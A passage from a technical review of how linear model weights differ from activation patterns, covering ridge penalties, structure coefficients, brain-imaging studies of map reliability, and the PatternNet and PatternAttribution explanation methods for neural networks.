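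Σₙ (xᵢ(n) − aᵢŝ(n)) ŝ(n) = 0

This is the theorem's requirement that the remainder be uncorrelated with the output, so the solution is the same pattern. Haufe and colleagues credit this approach to *Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* (2005), but Parra, Alvino and colleagues had already derived the formula in *Linear Spatial Integration for Single-Trial Detection in Encephalography* (2002). They called the result a "sensor projection" and used it to check whether a classifier was picking up activity from the expected part of the brain or from something else that varied with the task, such as eye movements.

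The regression form makes it easy to add assumptions about the signal. If a researcher expects the signal to appear in only a few channels, a lasso penalty on the entries of a will set the small ones to zero. With a single output, this penalty moves every entry towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. Unlike sparsity in a filter, sparsity in a pattern reflects the assumption that the signal is confined to a few places. Other penalties can favour patterns that vary smoothly from one location to the next. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, sparse patterns were slightly but not significantly less accurate than ordinary ones, and were more accurate when there were fewer observations.

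One can also run the conversion backwards. Solving the formula for the weights gives

W = Σx⁻¹ A Σŝ

van Vliet and Salmelin (2020), in *Post-hoc modification of linear models*, used this to improve models after training. They break the weights down into the data covariance, the pattern and the covariance of the outputs, change one or more of these, and multiply them together again. Their example is a model that estimates from EEG how closely a person associates two words. Researchers know that the relevant response, the N400, occurs about 400 milliseconds after the second word appears. It is hard to turn this into a rule about weights, since readings from other times may be useful for cancelling noise. It is easy to turn it into a rule about the pattern, by shrinking entries far from 400 milliseconds. van Vliet and Salmelin also averaged each person's pattern with those of other participants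 and refined the estimate of the covariance. Such changes made both a ridge regression model and a logistic regression model more accurate.

The term Σx⁻¹ can be understood as a form of whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between features and gives every direction the same variance. If the data and the pattern are both whitened, the best filter has the same direction as the whitened pattern. Filter and pattern point in different directions in the original data only because those data are not white.

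### When the pattern needs no model

For the most familiar linear models, the conversion leads back to a much simpler analysis. Least-squares regression on a target y has the weights

w = Σx⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

Multiplying by Σx, as the theorem requires, gives

Σx w = Cov(x, y)

The pattern is therefore proportional to the covariance of each feature with the target, a mass-univariate analysis that doesn't require training a model. The pattern for linear discriminant analysis doesn't require one either, because it is the difference between the class averages. In the Gaussian example, averaging each channel over the trials in each class and subtracting one average from the other would give the same map. The result also holds exactly in any finite dataset, as long as training and conversion use the same observations and the sample covariance matrix has an inverse.

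Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that such models improve the estimate of the target but do not make the results more interpretable than a mass-univariate analysis. The model is still useful because its accuracy on new trials shows how well all the features together predict the target. In the Gaussian example, combining the channels greatly reduces errors, while the map stays the same.

The equivalence is not exact for models with a penalty or with a different measure of error. In ridge regression, the weights are proportional to (Σx + λI)⁻¹ Cov(x, y), so multiplying by Σx no longer cancels the inverse. For the Gaussian example, the pattern is proportional to

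(0.4005 + 3.27λ, −0.30λ)

A stronger penalty makes the filter look more like the true pattern, but it makes the converted pattern worse:

| λ | Filter: channel 2 relative to channel 1 | Pattern: channel 2 relative to channel 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.26 | −0.08 |
| No upper limit | approaches 0 | approaches −0.09 |

The penalty prevents the filter from cancelling all the noise it could, and the noise left in the output is related to channel 2. The error looks small partly because channel 2 varies little. When each entry is divided by its channel's standard deviation, the ratio at λ = 1 is −0.38. With a known target and plenty of data, the plain covariance of each channel with the target would have been more accurate. The ridge pattern still correctly describes what this model picks up, which may be what a researcher wants to know.

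Logistic regression, which fits class probabilities instead of minimising squared errors, can also have a pattern that differs from the plain covariance. For Gaussian classes with equal covariances, however, this difference fades as the data grow, because the weights approach those of linear discriminant analysis. Haufe and colleagues' simulation with 64 channels is consistent with this. The patterns from logistic regression, with and without penalties, had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. So did the mass-univariate covariance, which relates each channel directly to the target without a classifier, and none of the differences among them was significant. The conversion therefore corrected the weight maps but showed no advantage over the covariance.

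The conversion's clearest advantage is in unsupervised analysis, where no target exists. An analyst cannot compute a channel's covariance with an unknown brain rhythm, but can extract the rhythm with independent component analysis and then compute the channel's covariance with the output.

### Covariance maps and correlation maps

Mass-univariate studies often map correlations instead of covariances, and the two maps can look quite different. A correlation divides the covariance by the feature's standard deviation, which includes its noise. Suppose two electrodes record the same brain response, with a variance of 1. The first also records the heartbeat, with a variance of 4, and the second records weaker noise, with a variance of 0.25. Both have a covariance of 1 with the response, but their correlations with it are 0.45 and 0.89. The covariance map shows that the response is equally strong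 at both electrodes, while the correlation map shows that it is easier to detect at the second.

This happened in Haufe and colleagues' simulation, where the distractor covered one of the two corners that contained the signal. The correlation map had high values only in the other corner. Its correlation with the true pattern was 0.87, significantly lower than the covariance map's.

Covariance maps can highlight channels that vary a lot but are only weakly related to the target. For example, eye movements produce much larger voltages than most brain responses. If an electrode near the eyes has a standard deviation of 50 microvolts and a correlation of only 0.05 with a target of variance 1, its covariance with the target is 2.5. An electrode with a standard deviation of 1 microvolt and a correlation of 0.9 has a covariance of 0.9, so the covariance map would be brightest near the eyes. Haufe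 and colleagues say this result is not technically wrong, since the eye signal does vary with the target, but they consider a correlation map reasonable for highlighting channels where the task-related signal is both strong and closely tied to the task. Correlations are also the natural choice when features have different units, because the covariance of a reaction time in milliseconds is a thousand times that of the same time in seconds.

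### Structure coefficients

Statisticians in education and psychology were using a close relative of the pattern decades before the theorem. A structure coefficient is the correlation between one predictor and the score that a model computes from all of them:

rᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŝ) / (SD(xᵢ) × SD(ŝ))

where SD is the standard deviation. This is the single-output pattern after dividing each entry by its feature's standard deviation, up to a common scale. Schneider (2004), in *Comparison of the Usefulness of Within-Group and Total-Group Structure Coefficients*, takes the formulas for discriminant analysis from Cooley and Lohnes, who published them in 1971.

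Structure coefficients treat suppressors as patterns do, giving 0.90 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2 in the Gaussian example. They also have the same awkward property as patterns. In least-squares regression, a structure coefficient equals the predictor's correlation with the target divided by R, the correlation between the model's output and the target. For channel 1 this is 0.83/0.92, or 0.90. Since R is the same for every predictor, structure coefficients rank predictors in the same order as their plain correlations with the target.

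The choice between full and within-class covariances arose here too. According to Schneider, Huberty proposed in 1975 to use all the data when they represent a single population, and within-group correlations when the groups are separate populations with identical covariance matrices. In the Gaussian example, the within-group coefficients are 0.64 and 0. For discriminant analysis, both versions of a variable's coefficient are proportional to the difference between its group means divided by its standard deviation. They differ only in whether that standard deviation includes the difference between the groups.

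Schneider tested Huberty's rule by drawing samples from two populations with identical covariances, where the within-group version should have done better. She counted how often the coefficients fell within the range expected from very large samples. With 100 people per group and two weakly correlated variables, the within-group coefficients fell in that range 67 percent of the time, against 61 percent for the other version, when only one variable differed between the groups by one standard deviation. When both variables differed by that amount, the within-group version did worse, at 69 percent against 79. Overall, the results did not support the rule. Schneider also states that the squared coefficients must add up to one. Squared correlations with a score generally do not, as the within-group values of 0.64 and 0 show, so the comparison appears to concern only the relative sizes of the coefficients.

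Finch and Laking (2008), in *Evaluation of the Use of Standardized Weights for Interpreting Results*, mention a different complaint, that structure coefficients can lead researchers to identify too many variables as important for separating groups. For example, a channel that only repeats another one with extra noise has a best weight of zero, but its structure coefficient is 0.82 if the signal, the first channel's noise and the extra noise all have the same variance. Counting the redundant channel as important is a mistake if the goal is to predict with the fewest variables, but not if the goal is to find every place where the signal appears.

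### Limits of patterns

Even a useless output has a pattern. In the Gaussian example, a filter of (0, 1) passes on only channel 2, which contains no information about the class. Its pattern is (−2, 1), where the entry for channel 1 is larger in magnitude because the noise in the two channels is correlated. A reader who mistook this output for an estimate of the class might take the strong entry on channel 1, which does carry the signal, as confirmation. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise judging a pattern together with its output. If a classifier cannot predict new trials better than chance, its pattern may not be worth interpreting.

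Noise in the output does not always distort the pattern. If both electrodes in the heartbeat example have hiss with a variance of 1, the best weights are proportional to (5, −4). The output then contains some hiss and some heartbeat, but multiplying the covariance of all the data by these weights gives (14, 0), which is still the correct pattern up to scale. At the second electrode, the remaining heartbeat and hiss cancel exactly. This cancellation holds for the least-squares filter but generally not for other filters.

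A different problem arises when two processes vary together. Suppose the heart beats more strongly when the brain response is larger, so the two have a covariance of 0.5. The filter (1, −1) still extracts the brain response perfectly, but the pattern is now (1.5, 0.5), with a positive entry at the electrode that records only the heartbeat. Parra and colleagues showed in 2002 that the regression recovers a process's own pattern if that process is uncorrelated with all the others, and that otherwise the result includes every activity correlated with the output.

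Mass-univariate maps have the same limitation, and statistical analysis alone cannot remove it. Haufe and colleagues note that two brain processes may occur together because of how the brain works or because the experimenter presented two stimuli together, and that the recording cannot show which. They do not consider the resulting map misleading, because in such a case the heartbeat electrode does carry information about the brain response.

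The formula also requires a linear model. A nonlinear model has no fixed matrix W to multiply by the covariances, and Haufe and colleagues expect an exact conversion only in very special cases. One can still regress the data on the model's outputs with a straight line or a curve, though a straight line will miss any feature that is high for both large and small outputs and low in between.

Another option is the feature importance ranking measure, which Zien and others introduced in 2009. It is the standard deviation, across a feature's values, of the model's average output over all observations with each value. In the Gaussian example, where the output is x₁ + 2x₂, fixing channel 2 at some value t makes the average of channel 1 equal to −2t, so the average output is zero for every t. Channel 2 therefore scores zero, as it does in the pattern. The measure applies to any model, including a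 deep network. However, a standard deviation has no sign, so the score does not show whether the output rises or falls with the feature. For continuous features such as pixel brightness, one also has to estimate the averages from observations with similar values, because few will match exactly.

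## Weights and patterns in brain recordings

A good model can put large weights on features without signal, but the examples so far do not show how often this happens in practice. That depends on how much noise the channels of a real recording share and whether the model has enough data to learn to cancel it. Researchers have studied this with simulations, where they know the true pattern, and with real recordings, where they must judge a map by other means.

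In a simulation with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues mixed each dataset of 1,000 samples from 10 percent signal, 60 percent distractor and 30 percent other noise. The converted patterns still matched the true pattern almost perfectly, and much more closely than the raw filters did.

The filters also varied more from one dataset to the next than the patterns did, partly because of the design. The signal and the distractor kept the same patterns throughout, but the other noise had a new random covariance matrix in each dataset, and the best filter depends on the noise. Haufe and colleagues say they often see the same thing in real data, where recordings of one person in one session can yield quite different filters but similar patterns. They therefore consider it safer to average patterns than filters.

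### Checks against physiology

Nobody knows the true patterns in a real EEG recording, but physics limits what they can look like. The tissue and bone between the brain and the electrodes blur the brain's voltages, and contributions from different places add up:

x = Lv + noise

Here v lists the electrical activity at each point in the brain, and the matrix L gives the voltage each point produces at each electrode. If a component comes from one small patch of cortex, its pattern should match the scalp map of a single dipole, a tiny current source with a position and a direction.

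Haufe and colleagues tested this on five minutes of EEG from a person resting with closed eyes in a parked car. From 59 electrodes they extracted components of the alpha rhythm, which oscillates 8 to 13 times per second, and analysed the five with the clearest rhythm. They searched a model of the head for the dipole that best explained each component's pattern, and then for the one that best explained its filter. The maps of the fitted dipoles correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the filters at only 0.27 to 0.56.

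This is evidence for the conversion because the formula uses no anatomical information. It uses only the filters and the covariances of the data, yet it produced maps that a single source in a real head could generate. The sources were also in plausible places. Two lay on either side of the central region, where the motor system has its own rhythm, and three lay at the back of the head, near the visual cortex. The filters had their largest weights over the central region for all five components, including the three from the back. The dipoles that best fit the filters lay at the surface of the brain, and would have ended up in the skull or skin if the search had extended that far.

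The test is weaker evidence that each component has only one source. All brain signals are blurred by the time they reach the EEG electrodes, so a map of covariances tends to be smooth, and a dipole can fit a smooth map more easily than a jagged one.

Filters are jagged because they have to undo the blurring. Suppose that two neighbouring electrodes record two sources as x₁ = s₁ + 0.8s₂ and x₂ = 0.8s₁ + s₂. The pattern of the first source is (1, 0.8), which is positive at both electrodes. To extract that source, one has to subtract most of the second reading:

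x₁ − 0.8x₂ = 0.36s₁

The filter is therefore proportional to (1, −0.8), with opposite signs at neighbouring electrodes. Haufe and colleagues stress that looking for the source of a filter is a mistake, and that they did so only as a demonstration. They also warn that linear models cannot recover the true sources from nonlinearly processed EEG, because the voltages no longer simply add after such processing.

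Their other example combined fMRI with recordings from an electrode in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque. They looked for the weighted sum of voxels and the weighted sum of electrical frequencies, at various delays, that were most correlated. Both filters had large weights where expected, at voxels around the electrode and at high frequencies about 5 seconds before the blood response. The filters looked noisy, while the patterns showed a smooth response that spread along the layers of the cortex and faded quickly across them. Here, converting the filters to patterns made the maps clearer, but someone reading the raw weights would have reached much the same conclusion about where and when the response occurred.

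### Recordings in which raw weights do well

In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected that Haufe and colleagues' examples are special cases with weak signals. To test a wider range of cases, they added artificial signals to real noise, recorded from 38 usable electrodes implanted in the skull of a resting patient with epilepsy. They cut the recording into trials, assigned these at random to two imaginary conditions, and added a one-second rise in activity to the trials of one condition.

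They varied the number of channels with an added signal from 2 to all 38, and the signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 8, for 285 combinations. For each, they trained a support vector machine (a common linear classifier) and a sparse method that selects whole channels. They then ranked the channels by their contribution to the classifier and counted a false positive when a channel without an added signal ranked high.

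False positives appeared only when the signal-to-noise ratio was low, and they seldom reached the top ten. The sparse method produced fewer. Averaged over all combinations, the cosine similarity between the channels' contributions and the true signal was 0.84 for the support vector machine and 0.72 for the sparse method, where 1 means the same direction. A mass-univariate test also produced false positives, at signal-to-noise ratios above 4. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes stand in for the signal, but admit it is hard to tell whether a particular study is such a case.

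These results are compatible with the 64-channel simulation because the two studies varied different things. Suppressor variables arise from noise that channels share. Haufe and colleagues added a strong distractor that overlapped with the signal, whereas Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda left the correlations in one patient's recording as they were. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda expect other kinds of data, such as fMRI, to be smoother across space, and suggest repeating the test on them.

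A stronger signal does not by itself remove the weights on suppressors. In the formula w ∝ Σ⁻¹a, doubling the pattern a doubles every weight and leaves their relative sizes unchanged. The false positives probably disappeared for another reason. The classifiers had 116 trials and 38,038 features (38 channels at 1,001 time points), far too few trials to learn the covariance of the noise. Under a strong penalty, the weights of a support vector machine approach the difference between the class averages, which is the pattern. When the signal is strong, a classifier can also do very well without cancelling noise, and the support vector machine made no errors in 38 percent of the combinations. Many of the false positives at low signal-to-noise ratios may have been chance weights rather than suppressors.

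The top-ten criterion is also hard to apply to realistic cases. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda found that in 16 real datasets, typically 2 to 20 percent of channels responded selectively to faces. That would be at most seven of the 38 channels here, so a list of ten would include some channels without signal, unless the classifier had dropped them all.

The study shows that raw weights are not always misleading. The largest weights may well fall on the right channels when the signal is strong, trials are few and the noise is only moderately correlated. A researcher can't confirm this from the weights alone, but can easily compute the pattern and compare the two.

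### A score for interpretability

Kia (2016), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding*, proposed a measure of how far a weight map can be trusted. Suppose we train a classifier on m resampled versions of the data and scale each weight vector to length 1, giving w₁, …, wₘ. Let t be the true map, also of length 1. Kia defines interpretability as the average over j of wⱼ·t, the cosine of the angle between wⱼ and t.

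This score is the product of two others. Let u be the sum of the estimated maps, rescaled to length 1. Reproducibility is the average of wⱼ·u, which is high when the maps resemble one another. Representativeness is u·t, which is high when their common direction is close to the truth. Since the average of the maps is some multiple r of u, reproducibility is r(u·u) = r, and

interpretability = r(u·t) = reproducibility × representativeness

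In the two-channel Gaussian example, the true map is (1, 0) and the best filter is proportional to (1, 2). With unlimited data, every sample gives the same filter, so reproducibility is 1, but representativeness is 1/√5, or about 0.45. When Kia added a lasso penalty and increased it until the second weight reached zero, interpretability rose to 1 and accuracy fell from 98.8 to 92.9 percent.

Kia also tested the idea on magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. Sixteen people viewed faces and scrambled faces, and a lasso classifier was trained to distinguish the two using 76,500 features, one for each sensor and time point. Since the true map was unknown, Kia used in its place the difference between the average responses to the two kinds of image, which is the pattern of a least-squares classifier. Choosing the penalty for performance alone gave a performance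 score of 0.83 and an interpretability score of 0.31. Choosing it for the average of the two scores gave 0.79 and 0.62.

Kia concludes that regularisation can make weights more interpretable if researchers do not choose its strength by performance alone, and proposes to amend Haufe and colleagues' claim that it cannot. The Gaussian example supports this, but the penalty works there by giving up noise cancellation. The lasso also happens to suit that example, because the true map has a single nonzero entry. The MEG result is less convincing because Kia selected the penalty partly by how closely the weights matched the difference between the averages, and then scored them against the same difference. A researcher who trusts that difference as a reference could look at it directly and would not need the weights.

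According to Kia, the main practical obstacle to Haufe and colleagues' conversion is that small samples give poor estimates of the covariance matrix. For 76,500 features, this matrix has almost 3 billion distinct entries. The pattern of a classifier with one output requires only the covariance of each feature with that output, or 76,500 numbers. These estimates still contain sampling error, so a converted map may change when different people take part.

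### Reliability across groups of people

Studies that predict behaviour from functional connectivity have measured this directly. Functional connectivity is the correlation over time between the activity of two brain regions. Several hundred regions give tens of thousands of connections, usually far more than there are participants.

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, used 70,500 connections to predict fluid intelligence, vocabulary and overall cognition in healthy young adults. They drew 400 unrelated people, split them into halves of 200, trained a model on each half and compared the two sets of weights, repeating this 100 times. Their measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which here equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets. They also predicted sex, which is much easier. The table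 gives the average ICCs, with a range where there were three cognitive measures:

| Model | Cognition, raw | Cognition, converted | Sex, raw | Sex, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.01–0.04 | 0.20–0.33 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Ridge | 0.11–0.15 | 0.18–0.36 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.16–0.25 | 0.23–0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Kernel ridge regression predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar connectivity. Conversion improved the ICC on average in every case but one, but also made it vary more across splits. For cognition, the standard deviation of the ICC across splits was at most 0.09 for raw weights and between 0.16 and 0.30 for converted ones. In one typical split, the converted map for fluid intelligence had positive weights in the temporal cortex for one half of the people, and mainly in the prefrontal cortex and striatum for the other half. Doubling the sample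 to 800 did not significantly improve the converted weights for cognition.

Earlier studies had reported much better agreement because, as Tian and Zalesky found, many of them compared weights across cross-validation folds, whose training sets contain mostly the same people. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight ninths of their members. The ICC of the ridge weights was above 0.98 when measured this way.

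*Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (Chen, Ooi and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis with 5,260 children and 36 measures of behaviour. With about 2,600 children in each half, the converted weights had average ICCs of 0.75 for cognition, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health. The raw weights were unreliable even with this many children. Converted weights were more reliable for measures that the models predicted more accurately.

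The two studies reached different results on the reliability of mass-univariate maps. Tian and Zalesky found these maps slightly more reliable than the weights of any predictive model, though their reliability was still below 0.4 for cognition. Chen and colleagues found converted weights much more reliable than univariate correlations. Plain least squares would give identical converted and univariate maps, so the difference Chen and colleagues found must come from the penalties or from other kinds of model.

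Ridge regression shows how a penalty could have this effect. Along an axis where the features have variance v and covariance c with the target, the univariate map has the entry c, the raw weights are proportional to c/(v + λ), and the converted weights are proportional to vc/(v + λ). With λ = 1, the raw weights multiply the covariance by 0.1 on an axis of variance 9 and by 0.5 on an axis of variance 1, while the converted weights multiply it by 0.9 and 0.5. Raw weights thus emphasise directions in which people differ little, where chance can easily obscure a weak relationship. Converted weights give these directions less emphasis, even compared with the univariate map. If the high-variance directions contain most of the reproducible relationship with behaviour, converted maps will agree better between samples.

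The weights may agree better without being more accurate, because the penalty also shrinks any real signal in the weak directions. Chen and colleagues prove that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a low error in feature importance. For example, a procedure that ignored the data and always returned the same map would be perfectly reliable. *Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices* describes a way to make weights more stable by adding artificial brain data to the training set, and repeats the warning.

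### Current practice

Converting weights to patterns is now common in this kind of research. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* states that most previous studies interpreted either the regression weights or the features that a model selected, and calls this potentially "highly misleading". Its example works like the heartbeat recording, but the distractor is head motion, a well-known source of noise in fMRI. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses nearly the same example to justify converting its weights, and *Neuroanatomy Reflects Individual Variability in Impulsivity in Youth* cites reliability as a further reason for conversion.

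The study of ethnicity and race computes the covariance of each connection with the model's predictions for the people it was trained on, while *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* correlates features with predictions for people left out of training. The choice of people matters when a model overfits, because its predictions for the training group then nearly reproduce the true scores and the converted map comes close to a univariate one. Predictions for new people show what the model picks up in general.

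*Multilayer meta-matching*, which adapts models trained on large datasets to smaller ones, relies more heavily on conversion. It treats the converted weights of a model trained on a full dataset as a "pseudo ground truth" for judging other models. One of its datasets comes from the Human Connectome Project's study of young adults. Tian and Zalesky used data from the same project and found ICCs below 0.4 for cognition with 400 people in each half. Agreement with such a reference is therefore only weak evidence that a map is correct.

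The clinical study *Predicting long-term outcome in anorexia nervosa* examined a classifier that separated patients from healthy people by brain structure. It reported each feature's correlation with the classifier's risk score and the share of subsamples in which that correlation was significant. It also used permutation importance, which measures how much a model's performance drops after shuffling one feature's values, to find features with information that the others lacked. A suppressor can have high permutation importance even though its pattern entry is zero, because shuffling it stops the model from cancelling noise.

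Some studies still show raw weight maps, including Kromm and colleagues' study of hand gestures. In software such as MNE-Python, researchers can choose to plot either weights or patterns. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained their classifiers in PRoNTo, a brain imaging toolbox they had helped write, and based their channel rankings on the raw weights.

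## PatternNet and PatternAttribution in deep networks

A deep network has no single filter to convert into a pattern, because its gradient changes from one input to the next. But each of its units is a linear model, usually followed by a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero. Kindermans and colleagues therefore computed a pattern for every unit and traced the network's output back to the pixels using these patterns in place of the weights. They called the two versions of this procedure PatternNet and PatternAttribution.

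"Learning how to explain neural networks: PatternNet and PatternAttribution" argues that an explanation method should be right for linear models before anyone uses it on networks with millions of parameters. A linear model is the simplest neural network, and researchers who generate the data themselves know what the right explanation is. Several popular methods give wrong explanations even in this simple case.

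### Function, signal and attribution

For a linear model with filter w and pattern a, scaled so that w·a = 1, Kindermans and colleagues distinguish three things an explanation might show. The last column of the table gives their values in the heartbeat example when the brain response is 1 and the heartbeat is 3. The electrode readings are then (4, 3), and the output is y = 4 − 3 = 1.

| | Formula | Meaning | Example |
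|---|---|---|---|
| Function | w | How the output responds to each feature | (1, −1) |
| Signal | a·y | The part of the data that varies with the output | (1, 0) |
| Attribution | w ⊙ a·y | How much each feature's share of the signal adds to the output | (1, 0) |

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries without adding them up. Because w·a = 1, the attributions always sum to the output.

Signal and attribution are equal in this example, but they differ if the second electrode also picks up the brain response at half strength. The pattern is then (1, 0.5) and the best filter is (2, −2). For an output of 1, the signal is (1, 0.5) and the attribution is (2, −1). The second electrode gets a negative score because subtracting its reading removes some of the brain response along with the heartbeat.

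A common way to compute attributions is to multiply each feature by its gradient. In the heartbeat example this gives

(4 × 1, 3 × −1) = (4, −3)

These scores also sum to 1, but they depend on the heartbeat. If the heartbeat had been 30, they would have been (31, −30), for the same brain response and the same output. The reason is that the data consist of signal and distractor, so

w ⊙ x = w ⊙ s + w ⊙ d = (1, 0) + (3, −3)

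The entries of w ⊙ d cancel when the model sums them, but a heat map shows each entry separately. Kindermans and colleagues argue that these uncancelled terms make many heat maps look noisy.

The basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has the same problem. It passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, and at each unit divides the share it receives among the inputs in proportion to each input's value times its weight. In a 2016 paper, Kindermans and colleagues prove that in networks with only ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values), the result equals gradient times input. Each hidden unit's value appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, so it cancels.

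DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation, two methods known for crisp pictures, compute a gradient but discard negative values on the way back through the ReLUs. A linear model has no ReLUs, so both methods return the filter, (1, −1).

### Estimating the signal

Each of these methods implies a guess about which part of the data is signal. Kindermans and colleagues write this guess as an estimator S(x), and treat the remainder, x − S(x), as the distractor. If the filter works well, the signal should produce the whole output and the distractor none of it:

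w·S(x) = y and w·(x − S(x)) = 0

These conditions are too weak to identify the signal. For any vector u with w·u ≠ 0, the estimate u·y/(w·u) satisfies both.

They therefore add a measure of quality:

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(y, v·(x − S(x)))

The vector v is any set of weights on the remainder. If some weighted sum of the remainder still predicts the output y, the estimator has missed some of the signal, and ρ is lower. Regressing y on the remainder gives the best v.

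Their paper compares several estimators of the signal. The identity estimator, S(x) = x, treats all the data as signal and leads to gradient times input. The filter-based estimator, S(x) = w·y/(w·w), assumes that the signal lies along the filter, as DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation implicitly do. The linear estimator, S(x) = a·y, uses the pattern from brain imaging, a = cov(x, y)/σy², where σy² is the variance of y, so the remainder, x − S(x), is uncorrelated with the output.

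In the heartbeat example, with a variance of 1 for the brain response and 4 for the heartbeat, the estimators compare as follows:

| Estimator | Estimated signal | Remainder | Attribution | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | (4, −3) | undefined |
| Filter-based | (0.5, −0.5) | (3.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.76 |
| Linear | (1, 0) | (3, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The filter-based estimator's ρ is below 1 because it leaves half of the brain response in the remainder. The identity estimator leaves no remainder, so ρ cannot penalise it.

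Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, show that this is one case of a more general problem. An estimator that returns the signal plus m times the distractor leaves a remainder of (1 − m) times the distractor, which contains no information about the output. With m = 2 the estimate in the example is (7, 6), mostly heartbeat, and ρ is still 1. They propose to score the correlation between the output and the best weighted sum of the estimated signal, then subtract the corresponding correlation for the remainder. This score doesn't exclude their own counterexample, because applying the filter to (7, 6) gives 7 − 6 = 1, the exact output, so the estimated signal gets a perfect score. The form of the linear estimator does exclude it, because the estimate has to be a fixed vector times the output and so cannot include a heartbeat that varies independently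 of the output.

### Units with a ReLU

A ReLU complicates the choice of pattern because it outputs zero for all negative sums. The weights need to cancel distractors only for inputs that activate the unit, and the signal may differ between those inputs and the rest.

Suppose a unit subtracts the brightness of a right-hand pixel from that of a left-hand pixel. Each image has a bright spot on one of the two pixels, equally often on each, and the lighting of the scene adds the same amount d to both, where d averages zero after preprocessing. A spot of strength p on the left gives the readings (p + d, d) and activates the unit, while a spot on the right gives (d, p + d) and switches it off. Over all images, the linear pattern is (0.5, −0.5). But whenever the unit is active, the spot is on the left and the right-hand pixel contains only lighting, so the correct pattern for those images is (1,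 0).

Kindermans and colleagues therefore give each unit two patterns, a₊ for inputs with y > 0 and a₋ for the rest. Let π₊ be the share of inputs with y > 0, and let E₊ and E₋ denote averages over the two groups. The covariance of the inputs with the output splits into two parts:

cov(x, y) = π₊(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) + (1 − π₊)(E₋[xy] − E₋[x]E[y])

The covariance of the signal with the output splits in the same way. A good estimator makes the two covariances equal, and one way to achieve this is to make each part equal separately. For active inputs the signal is a₊·y, so

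E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y] = a₊(E₊[y²] − E₊[y]E[y])

and therefore

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (E₊[y²] − E₊[y]E[y])

The denominator equals w times the numerator, so w·a₊ = 1. In the example with the bright spots, E[y] is zero and the formula gives (1, 0). The formula for a₋ is analogous.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) uses E₊[y] in place of E[y] in this formula, which makes the numerator the ordinary covariance among active inputs. The two versions can give different patterns when the distractor does not average zero. Suppose the brain response is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the heartbeat averages 1. The formula as Kindermans and colleagues print it gives (2.5, 1.5), while the version with E₊[y] gives the correct (1, 0). Distractors with a nonzero average are normal inside a network, because most units receive the outputs of earlier ReLUs, which are never negative.

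### The backward passes

Backpropagation computes a gradient by working backward from the output. Each unit multiplies the value it receives by its weights and passes the results to its inputs, except that inactive ReLUs pass on nothing. PatternNet estimates the signal by replacing each weight vector w with a₊ in this backward pass, and PatternAttribution estimates the attribution by replacing w with w ⊙ a₊.

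The difference is visible in a small network that takes x₁ − x₂, applies a ReLU and doubles the result. With readings of (4, 3), the hidden unit has the value 1 and the output is 2. The pattern of the hidden unit is (1, 0). The output unit has a single input with a weight of 2, so its pattern is 1/2.

| Method | Start | After the output unit | After the hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | (2, −2) |
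| PatternNet | 2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | (1, 0) |
| PatternAttribution | 2 | 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 | (2, 0) |

PatternNet recovers the brain response at each electrode, and PatternAttribution assigns the whole output to the first electrode. Gradient times input would give (8, −6).

Once the patterns are available, computing an explanation takes no more computation than an ordinary gradient. The image affects the PatternAttribution map only through the size of the output and the route the backward pass takes through active units and max-pooling. Two images with the same route therefore get the same map, apart from its scale.

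Kindermans and colleagues also describe PatternAttribution as a form of deep Taylor decomposition, which *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) introduced. This method compares each input with a root point, a similar input for which the output is zero, and divides the output among the features according to their share of the difference. The user has to choose the root point. Ideally it removes the detected object from a picture and leaves the trees and sky alone. The choice in PatternAttribution is x − a(w·x), which for the heartbeat recording is

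(4, 3) − (1, 0) = (3, 3)

This is the same recording without the brain response. Basic LRP uses a root point of zero, which removes the heartbeat too and gives (4, −3) again.

The learned root point can also keep PatternAttribution's maps unchanged when a constant is added to the input. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant to every input of a digit classifier and adjusted the network's internal constants so that its outputs stayed the same. Gradient times input and LRP then produced different maps, while PatternAttribution's maps stayed the same. In the heartbeat example, adding 10 to both electrodes changes gradient times input from (4, −3) to (14, −13), but the brain response and its pattern remain the same. For ReLU units, exact invariance requires the version of the formula with E₊[y]. With E[y], a constant shift m adds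 m(E₊[y] − E[y]) to the numerator and so changes the pattern.

### From handwritten digits to photographs

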